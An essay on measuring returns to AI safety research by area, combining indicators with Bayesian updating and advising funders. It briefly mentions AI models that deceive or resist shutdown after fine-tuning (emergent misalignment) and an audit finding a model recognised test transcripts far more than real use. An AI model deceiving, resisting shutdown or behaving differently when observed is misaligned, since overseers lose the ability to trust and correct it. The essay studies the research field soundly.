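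Nobody can run this test on the whole field yet, because attention to AI shows no sign of fading. It may be possible on a smaller scale, where a funder has left a research area or a company has closed a safety team. If the people who stayed in the area kept recruiting and publishing, and others kept using their results, the area no longer needed that outside support.

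## Tracking each research area separately

An area of AI safety that loses its funder may be at a different point on its returns curve from the rest of the field. Combining all the areas can hide this difference and make the field appear to be saturating when returns in part of it are about to rise quickly.

Suppose a field consists of an older and a newer research area. Each follows a logistic returns curve with a ceiling of 100 and a steepness of 1, and each receives one unit of effort a year, so years can stand in for effort. The older area reaches its midpoint in year 3 and the newer one in year 8.

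| Years | Progress in the older area | Progress in the newer area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 24 |
| 4 to 5 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 18 |
| 5 to 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 6 to 7 | 2.9 | 15.0 | 18 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.1 | 23.1 | 24 |

An observer in year 6 who knew only the totals would have seen gains of 24, 18 and 14 and concluded that the field was saturating. The older area is saturating, but the newer one is about to make its largest gains. If the field keeps splitting its effort evenly, the next two units will bring 18 points of progress, whereas putting both into the newer area would bring 38.

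The dip appears only because the midpoints are so far apart. At this steepness, two areas whose midpoints are less than about 2.6 years apart add up to a single smooth S, with no sign that there are two.

Averages can mislead in the other direction. Suppose each researcher in one area always produces one result a year, and each researcher in another always produces three. If the share of people in the more productive area rises from 20% to 60%, the field's average rises from 1.4 results per person to 2.2. The field seems to be accelerating, though returns haven't improved in either area.

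Topics in AI have very different growth curves. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics across 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, were almost absent before 2021, then went from about 128 papers in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly throughout.

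### Papers and staff by area

The tracker that classified safety papers from the three main machine learning conferences also assigned each paper to one of 17 areas. The totals below cover 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026.

| Area | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
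| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |

The other six areas have 53 papers between them, including 26 on policy and governance and 9 on control.

Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Monitoring, scheming and deception, and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. *Whose Safety?* instead ranks interpretability first in 2020, with 55.9% of safety papers. The two counts found only 26 and 34 papers for that year, so classifying a few borderline papers differently could reverse the ranking.

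An area's share of papers can also fall while the area grows. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability's share had fallen to 32.5% by 2025, even though its number of papers had risen from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations dropped from 17.6% to 0.6%, while its number of papers went from 6 to about 8.

Staffing figures are much rougher. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists the outputs of each research agenda and, for most agendas, estimates how many FTEs work on it. An agenda is narrower than an area, and interpretability alone includes 14 agendas. The last column below shows outputs per FTE.

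| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (interpretability) | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse engineering (interpretability) | 33 | 100–200 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Various red-teaming | 57 | 100+ | 0.6 at most |
| Safeguards | 6 | 100+ | 0.06 at most |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.4–4.4 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 | 0.3–1.7 |
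| Agent foundations | 10 | No estimate | – |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |

That column is unreliable for comparing returns, because an output can be a short post or a long experimental paper. It makes the learning-theoretic agenda, where three people work on a mathematical theory of agents, seem at least twice as productive as sparse coding. According to the Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the lists include only about 700 of the more than 2,000 links collected, and people and papers can appear under several agendas. Pragmatic interpretability and a catch-all "other interpretability" row have the same staff estimate, and their lists of names start the same way, so adding up the rows would count some people twice.

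The review can't be used to plot a growth curve either. Its number of links rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800, partly because the field grew and partly because its editors looked harder.

Grants can greatly understate the effort going into a research area because they leave out company spending and private investment. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post based on a database of 323 events since 2005, found only $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, and calculated that the area gets 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers directly, and investors put $50 million into a single interpretability start-up, Goodfire. Dividing papers by grants would therefore make returns look much higher than they are.

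For AI control, the only available evidence is counts of research outputs, which don't indicate the area's phase on the curve. There were nine conference papers in eight years, compared with 22 outputs in one year of the Shallow Review, which suggests that conferences miss most of the area's work.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is growing fast. In the *Genealogy*'s keyword search, the yearly number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network, rose from 69 in 2021 to 81, 125, 257 and then 657 in 2025. (The tracker's eight-year total is also 657, by coincidence.) The yearly growth rate rose from 17% to 156%. But preprints on AI safety as a whole grew slightly more over the same period, so interpretability has roughly kept pace with the field.

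Researchers also clearly build on earlier work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a free software library that lets researchers record, remove or replace activity inside a model while it runs. With it, each new team doesn't have to build the same tools.

The area's best-known method is the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is another network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of earlier research on sparse coding, so some of the work behind the method was done outside AI safety.

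Mechanistic interpretability researchers agree to some extent on the field's open problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contains a joint list by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. But Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations with different goals and assumptions. They propose a common framework for evaluating claims because the area's standards are still changing.

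Results are the weak point of research on sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which either the features or their activation patterns were partly random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

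Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that a sparse autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. This is a serious problem for measuring returns, because even years of rising or flat scores on such tests wouldn't settle whether research had progressed. Two other 2026 papers, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and the critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, take up related questions. Barez and colleagues list further faults, including duplicate features and features that change with the random starting point of training.

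Some leading researchers have changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to safety problems where it could test its progress on today's models. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for the area is "probably dead".

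The practical approach has had successes. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The *Genealogy* reports that an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with this method found that the model recognised a test in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts but in under 1% of real use.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced such an explanation, and that the text may be invented. It also argues that the contest is unfair, because interpretability researchers must do the extra work of looking inside a model and still beat methods that don't. Work then survives by winning the comparison rather than by producing understanding. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

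The pivot could mean that full reverse engineering is saturating far below the level people hoped for, or that it is still pre-threshold and needs a better idea before returns rise. Practical tools look more like an accelerating area, though the evidence is a few cases rather than a series of measurements over time. Interpretability therefore probably contains at least two curves, and treating it as one could mislead in the same way as treating the whole field as one.

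### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness probably contains two curves as well. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines robustness research as work on systems that generally do well but fail in certain circumstances. That definition covers both older work on image classifiers and newer work on language models, and returns could be falling on one while rising on the other.

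The growth is mostly in the newer work. In *Whose Safety?*, the combined count for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 6 papers in 2020 (18% of safety papers) to about 770 in 2025 (60%). Some of this growth comes from researchers applying their old methods to a new target.

Researchers in this area build on earlier work, but their results don't last as they do in mathematics, because attackers adapt and developers replace their models. Suppose researchers add 20 points of protection every year, but a quarter of all existing protection stops working each year. Total protection levels off at 80 points, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. The area would look saturated even though each researcher achieves as much as ever. An analyst should therefore measure new protection and lost protection separately, for instance by testing old defences against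 new attacks every year.

Robustness researchers agree unusually well on what counts as success, since an attack either works or doesn't. But UK AISI's testers broke every system they tried. Their data suggest that robustness depends mainly on how much effort developers put into defences. If so, more effort still brings returns, and progress on less dangerous subjects may be slow because developers have put little effort into them.

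Public papers are probably a poor measure of that effort. The Shallow Review estimates more than 100 FTEs each for red-teaming and safeguards, but lists 57 outputs for red-teaming and only 6 for safeguards. The big AI companies do much of the work on safeguards, and they have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a surprising side effect of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrow task. If the task is antisocial, the model may start to deceive people, resist shutdown or express extremist sympathies, although nobody trained it to. In *AI in 2025*, Gleave lists emergent misalignment among the harms that became more visible that year.

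The area is too young for a growth curve. The Shallow Review lists 17 outputs, but only for a single year, and the tracker has no category for it, so any conference papers must be scattered among other areas. A burst of early papers is also weak evidence of what comes next. Khanbayov and Kurban designed an early-warning test for AI topics about to surge. It caught 63% of the surges, but only 27% of the topics it flagged went on to surge. (Picking topics at random would have been right 13.5% of the time.)

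A young area can avoid a long pre-threshold phase if it can borrow methods that took others years to develop. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives emergent misalignment as an example of a problem that existing interpretability tools could help detect. These tools include probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

Inoculation prompting is a candidate remedy for emergent misalignment, in which developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that the model doesn't generalise from it to bad behaviour of every kind. The Shallow Review treats this as a separate agenda with four outputs, so an analyst who tracked only papers labelled "emergent misalignment" would count the discovery of the problem and miss some of the attempts to solve it.

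Researchers agree easily when there is one striking effect to explain, so their agreement is weak evidence so far. The early results fit accelerating returns, but they fit equally well with returns that diminished from the start because researchers took the easiest findings first. Later papers would be better evidence of acceleration if they used the first year's explanations to predict when the effect will occur, or to prevent it. If they mostly repeat the demonstration on new models, returns are probably already falling.

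### Agent foundations

With 27 conference papers in eight years, agent foundations could be pre-threshold, stalled or publishing elsewhere.

A keyword search finds hardly any preprints before 2024 because much of the field's early theory came out as forum posts and, as the *Genealogy* points out, the name is younger than the research. The count also depends on which agendas are included. The Shallow Review lists 10 outputs under agent foundations, but adding three neighbouring agendas (tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda) brings the total to 30.

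The area has also lost people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where it began, switched from research to communications and policy in 2024. The *Genealogy* adds that donors lost interest in abstract theories of agents once experiments on language models took over. When output falls after effort falls, the drop in output isn't evidence of low returns. Without an estimate of how many people work in the area, nobody can tell how much effort remains.

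In a stalled area, people still do research but no longer use one another's results. In a pre-threshold area, they would still disagree about basic concepts, but a few results would slowly become premises for later ones. An analyst could choose twenty well-known results, search forums and preprints for later work that relies on them, and count how many were used in each of the past ten years. A count that rises from a low level would suggest that the area is approaching its threshold. A count that stays near zero would fit either a stalled area or a pre-threshold area that hasn't begun to move, so it wouldn't distinguish between the two.

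For now, the conference data fit a small area with steady output better than a dying one. They don't justify a more specific judgement.

### Splits, mergers and new names

Curves for individual research areas depend on labels, and the labels change. Reward modelling, which trains a model to predict what people want, last appears in the *Genealogy*'s list of events in 2017. It became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train commercial chatbots. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and many people stopped thinking of it as safety research. An analyst who followed the old label would wrongly record a successful area as a failure.

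When research areas merge under one name, research can appear to have grown when it hasn't. Barez and colleagues describe how separate groups in language processing and computer vision came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* that probing existed long before that name, but people now often classify it as mechanistic. A search for the new term may therefore find recent probing papers but miss older ones.

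Search terms can greatly change a count. For 2024, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications in one database that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", while the *Genealogy* found 257 preprints with a wider set of terms. Even within a single dataset, Khanbayov and Kurban counted about 1,296 papers in 2025 under the topic "large language models" but 3,720 with any keyword containing "language model".

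Organisations also change their names. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so searching acknowledgements for the old name would make its support for safety research appear to be ending.

Four habits prevent most of these errors:

1. Sort the papers from every year by one list of areas, whatever their authors called them.
2. Keep a record of every split, merger and new name, with its date.
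3. When the list has to change, sort at least one year's papers by both the old and the new list, and measure the jump.
4. Keep counting an area after other fields absorb it, as a separate series.

The Shallow Review shows why the third habit matters. In 2025 its editors split and merged many agendas and replaced the top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods. They describe the new categories as specific to that year, so an apparent change in an agenda's output since the previous edition could easily come from the recategorization.

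### Choosing a level of detail

CSET's study divides its subject into three areas, the tracker uses 17, and the Shallow Review has about 70 agendas. How finely the field is divided can change which area ranks largest. Interpretability is the tracker's largest area, with 657 papers, but adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards would total 783 if merged. People also tend to draw finer distinctions in what they know best. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns of a likely bias towards familiar areas.

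Small areas have too few papers to track reliably. To tell a real doubling from chance with reasonable confidence, an analyst needs about 13 papers in one year and 26 in the next. Agent foundations has averaged fewer than four a year. Tracking many areas also raises the risk of false alarms. If each of 17 areas has a 5% chance of seeming to change phase when it hasn't, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%. With 70 agendas, an analyst should expect three or four false alarms.

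An area makes sense to track separately if its researchers share methods and a standard for success, and if a funder could support it without supporting its neighbours. It is worth dividing further if its parts are moving in opposite directions, as full reverse engineering and practical tools may be. If two areas use the same methods and have moved together for years, merging them loses little information and gives steadier numbers.

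Charts can help with a first look. Xue and colleagues plot each topic's recent growth against the average publication year of its papers, so old, slow-growing topics end up in one corner and new, fast-growing ones in the opposite corner. But a topic can look new just because it is growing, since growth makes the average publication year later. In data from 2020 to 2025, a topic with the same number of papers each year has an average publication year of 2022.5, while one that doubles every year has an average of 2024.1, even if both existed before 2020.

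### The case for a field-level curve

Some spending doesn't belong to any one area. Field-building, which includes fellowships and general funds, received $326 million of the $764 million in itemised grants in the *Genealogy*'s database. People who run a fellowship programme can't know which areas its fellows will work in five years later, so they need an estimate of what another researcher adds to the field as a whole.

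Areas also share tools and ideas. When someone uses a probe to detect emergent misalignment, the benefit counts toward emergent misalignment research, but much of the work was done in interpretability. Separate curves for each area would make interpretability look less valuable than it is and make progress on emergent misalignment seem to take less work than it does. A curve for the whole field includes both the work and the benefit.

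The strongest reason to keep a field-level curve is that researchers can move between areas. In the example at the start of this section, the field's next two units of effort bring 38 points instead of 18 if researchers can leave the older area for the newer one. A field whose researchers can't switch is just a collection of separate curves, but one whose researchers switch easily can keep its returns high as one area after another saturates.

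Publication records could show which description fits AI safety better. An analyst could take everyone with safety papers in at least two years, count how many changed area, and check whether they moved towards areas where results were improving. The tracker already lists each paper's area, so most of the remaining work would be matching authors' names.

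## Combining indicators that disagree

The indicators will often point to different phases, both for a single research area and for the whole field. Papers may multiply, as in an accelerating field, while researchers rarely check one another's results and disagree about which problems matter, as in a pre-threshold one. With Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in, an analyst can use all the indicators rather than only the most impressive one, and can see how close the phases are in probability.

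### Updating on three indicators

The procedure has five steps:

1. Treat the phases as rival hypotheses and give each a starting probability, or prior.
2. Before looking at the data, write down how likely each observation would be in each phase. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods.
3. For each phase, multiply the prior by the likelihood of every observation.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%.
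5. Change the priors and likelihoods, leave out each indicator in turn, and see whether the conclusion survives.

The example below starts with equal priors and uses three indicators: rapid growth in papers, a lack of independent verification, and disagreement about the open problems. Navaie's pilot suggested that alignment research lacks independent verification, and O'Brien and colleagues' survey found disagreement about the open problems on some topics. The likelihoods are illustrative. Good estimates are hard to get because studies of emerging fields seldom include the fields that failed.

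| Observation | Likelihood if pre-threshold | Likelihood if accelerating | Likelihood if saturating | Probabilities afterwards, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Rapid paper growth | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 21%, 57%, 21% |
| Little independent verification | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 37%, 49%, 14% |
| Disagreement on problems | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 57%, 38%, 5% |

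For the pre-threshold phase, the three likelihoods multiply to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192. The other two products are 0.128 and 0.018, all three add up to 0.338, and 0.192/0.338 is 57%. (The likelihoods in a row don't have to add up to 1, because each answers a separate question.)

Only the ratios between likelihoods matter. If every topic in machine learning grew this fast whatever its phase, all three numbers in the first row would be about 0.8, and paper growth would not help identify the phase. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make the same point in *Phantom Evidence*, where they argue that the value of a convincing result from generative AI as evidence depends on how often equally convincing results appear when the claim is false. They recommend measuring that rate on cases where the claim is known to be false. Here, that would mean calculating the same indicators for cold fusion and other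 fields that failed.

Writing down the likelihoods first also protects against cherry-picking, since an analyst who checks enough indicators will probably find one that suggests acceleration just by chance.

The fifth step matters a lot in this example:

| Change | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Leave out paper growth | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Leave out verification | 39% | 52% | 10% |
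| Leave out disagreement | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| Raise the likelihood of little verification in an accelerating field from 0.4 to 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Use priors of 20%, 50% and 30% | 36% | 59% | 5% |

Saturation stays unlikely throughout, but small choices change which of the other two phases is more likely. The evidence favours the pre-threshold phase over the saturating phase by a factor of nearly 11, but over the accelerating phase by a factor of only 1.5. An analyst should report these factors along with the final percentages so that readers can apply them to their own priors.

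*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience with a much larger model, which uses 206 indicators to assess whether people, chickens and AI systems are conscious. Starting from a prior of one in six, it gave language models from 2024 an 8% probability of being conscious. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking that number at face value because it depends heavily on the prior. Changing the prior had much less effect on how the systems ranked and on whether the evidence raised or lowered each system's probability.

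Intelligence analysts sometimes use a simpler method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. As Dhami et al. (2019) describe it, the analyst rates each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Here, an analyst might count one inconsistency for pre-threshold (the growth in papers), two for accelerating and three for saturating. These counts produce the same ranking but don't show that the first two hypotheses are nearly tied.

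### Signals that share a cause

Suppose the analyst now adds two more series of paper counts, which also show rapid growth, and treats each as independent evidence with the same likelihoods as the first. The probabilities become 17%, 81% and 2%. The analyst has gone from a near tie to being confident of acceleration, although all the new evidence is about papers.

Shiller and colleagues illustrate the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy to check it. Buying a different newspaper would be a little better, but the two would not be independent sources if both relied on the same wire report. AI safety's two main conference counts have a similar problem, since they include many of the same research papers and share much of their method.

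The likelihood for a second series should be the probability that it shows growth given both the phase and growth in the first series. This might be 0.95, 0.98 and 0.95 for the three phases, because overlapping counts nearly always rise together. Using those numbers for both extra series gives phase probabilities of 55%, 39% and 5%, almost the same as before. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) suggests an equivalent method for criminal evidence, which is to treat correlated pieces as a single joint event with one likelihood per hypothesis.

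When an analyst can't estimate these conditional likelihoods, a formula gives a rough idea. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three series with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and at that correlation no number of series is ever worth more than 2. Raising the paper-growth likelihoods to the power 1.5 gives 46%, 50% and 4%. Pre-threshold is ahead if the correlation is above about 0.56, and accelerating if it is lower.

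Counting each source once overcorrects unless its reports are copies of each other. In Shao and colleagues' setup, three agreeing reports from one source count as 3, 1.7, 1.27 or 1 independent reports as the dependence between them rises from none to complete. Telling two leading AI models to count each source once made their estimates worse when the reports' errors were independent.

Even if their errors are unrelated, extra paper counts can only make us surer that the number of papers rose, not that rising returns caused the increase. If we already knew for certain that papers had multiplied, another count would add nothing. All paper counts together can therefore contribute at most the factor of 0.8/0.3.

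It makes sense to group indicators that could share a cause. For AI safety, public attention could raise paper counts, headcounts and fellowship applications together, so these probably belong in one group with one set of likelihoods. Verification and agreement may belong in another, because researchers who can't agree on what would count as a solution have less reason to replicate one another's work. The original 57% depends on treating those two as independent, so it may include some double counting. If they were the same signal, the accelerating phase would be the most likely.

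Climate scientists have carried out the whole procedure on a question with far better data. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates to estimate how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C, and that range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C under other priors and further tests.

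Sherwood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence between lines of evidence. In the reinforcing kind, a shared error pushes two lines the same way, so the combined answer is too confident. In the buffered kind, it pushes them in opposite directions and partly cancels. They ignored buffered dependence, which at worst made their range too wide, and tested the one reinforcing case that worried them. Including the shared error only slightly widened the 90% range based on two of the lines, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because most of the uncertainty in each line was not shared with the other.

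AI safety has examples of both. Public attention is reinforcing because it makes several indicators look like acceleration at once. AI-assisted writing is probably buffered, because it adds papers, which suggests acceleration, but may lower the share of papers that anyone checks, which suggests the opposite. But unlike the climate evidence, most of AI safety's indicators come from the same few years of one boom, so most of their error could easily be shared.

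### Patterns that fit two phases

When two phases remain close, the next thing to measure is whatever they disagree about most. Some combinations are likely to come up often:

| Pattern | Two possible readings | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Many papers, little building on earlier results | Pre-threshold, with attention drawing people in; or accelerating, with papers too new for anyone to have used yet | Whether later work uses the papers once they are three years old |
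| Flat headcount, rising yearly results | Accelerating; or saturating, with more AI labour or with late results from earlier hiring | Results per dollar, including AI labour and computing, matched to the years when the work took place |
| Slower paper growth, high agreement | Saturating; or accelerating, but short of money or publishing less | What good applicants achieve when a funder offers more money |
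| Agreement falls after rising for years | Pre-threshold on a new problem; or saturating, as people leave exhausted methods for rival new ones | Whether older results still hold for newer AI systems |

In the first pattern, counting more papers wouldn't help, because both readings predict many papers. Sorting a sample of citations into uses and mentions would help a lot. Suppose that, given the three observations already counted, the chance of finding a clear rise in use is 0.1 if the field is pre-threshold, 0.6 if it is accelerating and 0.2 if it is saturating. Either result would then break the near tie. Starting from 57%, 38% and 5%, a clear rise would change the probabilities to 19%, 77% and 4%, and no clear rise would change them to 72%, 21% and 6%.

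Rising results with a flat headcount aren't enough to show acceleration, because people are only part of a field's effort. Suppose a field's 100 researchers produce 50 results one year and 60 the next. Spending on salaries stays at $20 million, but spending on AI labour and computing rises from $5 million to $10 million. Results and total spending have both risen by 20%, so results per dollar haven't changed, even though results per researcher have increased.

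### Delays between effort and results

Even with complete spending data, results usually arrive after the effort that produced them. Here is a field with constant returns, one result per unit of effort, where each result takes two years:

| Year | Effort | Results | Results divided by the same year's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
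| 4 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

An analyst in year 4 would report saturation. In year 5, headcount would be flat while results doubled, so the same analyst would report acceleration. But returns never changed, because dividing each year's results by the effort from two years earlier always gives 1.0.

If effort grows at a steady rate, a delay makes returns look too low but doesn't create a false trend. With growth of 21% a year and a delay of three years, the ratio is always 44% too low. A delay can create a false trend when growth speeds up or stops, as it may after a boom. Since nobody seems to know the typical delay in AI safety, an analyst should repeat the calculation with delays of, say, one, three and five years and distrust any trend that appears with only one of them.

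Indicators also have different delays. A preprint may appear a few months after the work begins, while the share of newcomers who supervise others within five years describes people who entered the field at least five years ago. If recent papers suggest acceleration and the supervision data suggest the pre-threshold phase, both could be right, because the field may have changed phase in between. Recording the period each indicator describes next to its likelihood would catch many of these false conflicts.

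### Indicators that become targets

Likelihoods can also go out of date because people respond to being measured. Under Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018), an analysis of over 120 million papers, argues that this has happened to citation-based measures, which are now distorted by self-citation, long reference lists and the large number of papers.

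In 2011, Italy introduced national rules that tied academic careers to such measures. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, tracked the share of each country's citations that came from within the country. After the rules came in, Italy's share rose to the highest in the G10, a group of large, rich economies, while its rate of international collaboration was the lowest. An analyst who took internal citations as a sign that researchers were building on each other's work could have mistaken this rise for a field becoming more cohesive.

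Targets can also distort the timing of publication. Brooks and Farkas (2026) describe research by Groen-Xu and colleagues on the UK's periodic assessment of universities. Work that appeared just before a deadline received fewer citations, and journals were more likely to retract it, perhaps because authors had rushed. A burst of papers before a funding deadline would therefore be weak evidence of growth.

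Rewarding publication counts does not always lower research quality. Australia, which began to distribute university funding partly by counting papers, is the standard cautionary example. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that the country's share of publications rose by 25% in a decade while its citation impact fell from sixth to tenth of 11 countries. But van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer data series, rejected Butler's conclusion and found that the quality of Australian research had gone up.

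In AI safety, funders are more likely to reward independent verification than any other indicator. Rewarding it would probably do some good, but it would also make the indicator less informative. In the earlier example, the chance of seeing plenty of verification is 0.2 in a pre-threshold field and 0.6 in an accelerating one, so seeing it triples the odds that the field is accelerating rather than pre-threshold. If every grant required a replication, those chances might rise to 0.7 and 0.8, and seeing plenty of verification would multiply the odds by only 1.14.

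Researchers could also arrange friendly replications. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026), which introduces a score for citations from outside a researcher's own network, lists ways to cheat it: asking strangers for citations, not citing co-authors, or publishing under several versions of one's name. The last would make a co-authorship network look more fragmented than it is.

An analyst should therefore record the date when each indicator becomes a target and use new likelihoods for data after that date. It would also help to keep at least one measure that no funder uses for individual grants, such as a random sample of citations read by hand.

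### If the curve isn't S-shaped

All the calculations so far assume that the field is on an S-shaped curve. If that is false, the procedure will still return three probabilities that add up to 100%, with no warning that none of the phases applies.

The simplest alternative is logarithmic returns, where every doubling of effort brings the same gain. Returns then diminish from the start, and there is no ceiling. Economists often use a more flexible equation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion:

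(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of the outcome, such as the efficiency of a piece of software, and I is the research effort at that moment. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once, and β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises. θ is a constant. If effort grows at a steady continuous rate and β is above zero, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, with no threshold and no plateau.

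Progress can also come in jumps. Erdil and colleagues show that the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved gradually for years, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. An S-curve fitted to the earlier years couldn't have predicted that. Returns might also depend on a field's current size instead of its accumulated effort. AI Impacts describes a framework like this, in which an organisation gains from growth only up to a certain size. Such a field could improve its returns by shrinking, which is impossible on the S-curve because accumulated effort can't fall.

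Telling these shapes apart requires data covering a wide range of effort. The forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, about the value of extra thinking, points out that progress towards a fixed limit can look logarithmic over a substantial range. On the first section's example curve, going from 60 to 120 units of effort adds 26.8 points of progress and going from 120 to 240 adds 0.1, whereas on a logarithmic curve the two gains would be equal. Data on effort may not help much, however. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort makes the Jones law fit significantly better than leaving effort out.

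The practical answer is to add a fourth hypothesis, that returns are logarithmic. Suppose the three observations have middling likelihoods of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 under this hypothesis, since a logarithmic curve implies little about verification or agreement. With equal priors of 25%, the posterior probabilities are 44% for pre-threshold, 29% for accelerating, 4% for saturating and 23% for logarithmic. The chance that returns are already diminishing rises from 5% to 27% without any new data, because the original three hypotheses left out logarithmic returns.

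### What the answer changes for a funder

Some decisions come out the same in every phase, so measuring the phase more accurately wouldn't improve them. Imagine a funder who can spend $200,000 to keep two engineers maintaining a free software library that 40 research groups use. Doing as much good through the funder's usual grants would cost $300,000 if the field is pre-threshold, $1 million if it is accelerating and $250,000 if it is saturating. All three figures are above $200,000, so the funder should pay the engineers whichever phase the field is in.

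Logarithmic returns would also make the phase irrelevant to some larger decisions, though a funder would still need to know total spending on each problem. A commenter on *Is AI safety still neglected?* argues that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, it should get ten times the resources. This follows because, with logarithmic returns, the value of another dollar is proportional to the size of the problem divided by total spending on it.

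The phase matters a great deal to a funder choosing whether to spend $5 million on new exploratory teams, which look for better concepts, or on expanding programmes that use existing methods. The table gives invented values in millions of dollars, measured as before, and averages them using the weights of 57%, 38% and 5% from the original example.

| Option | Pre-threshold | Accelerating | Saturating | Expected value |
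|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory teams | 10 | 6 | 7 | 8.3 |
| Expand existing programmes | 2 | 20 | 3 | 8.9 |

The funder should expand, even though the field is probably pre-threshold, because the returns to expansion are so high if the field is accelerating. But the decision is close, so a better measurement could change it.

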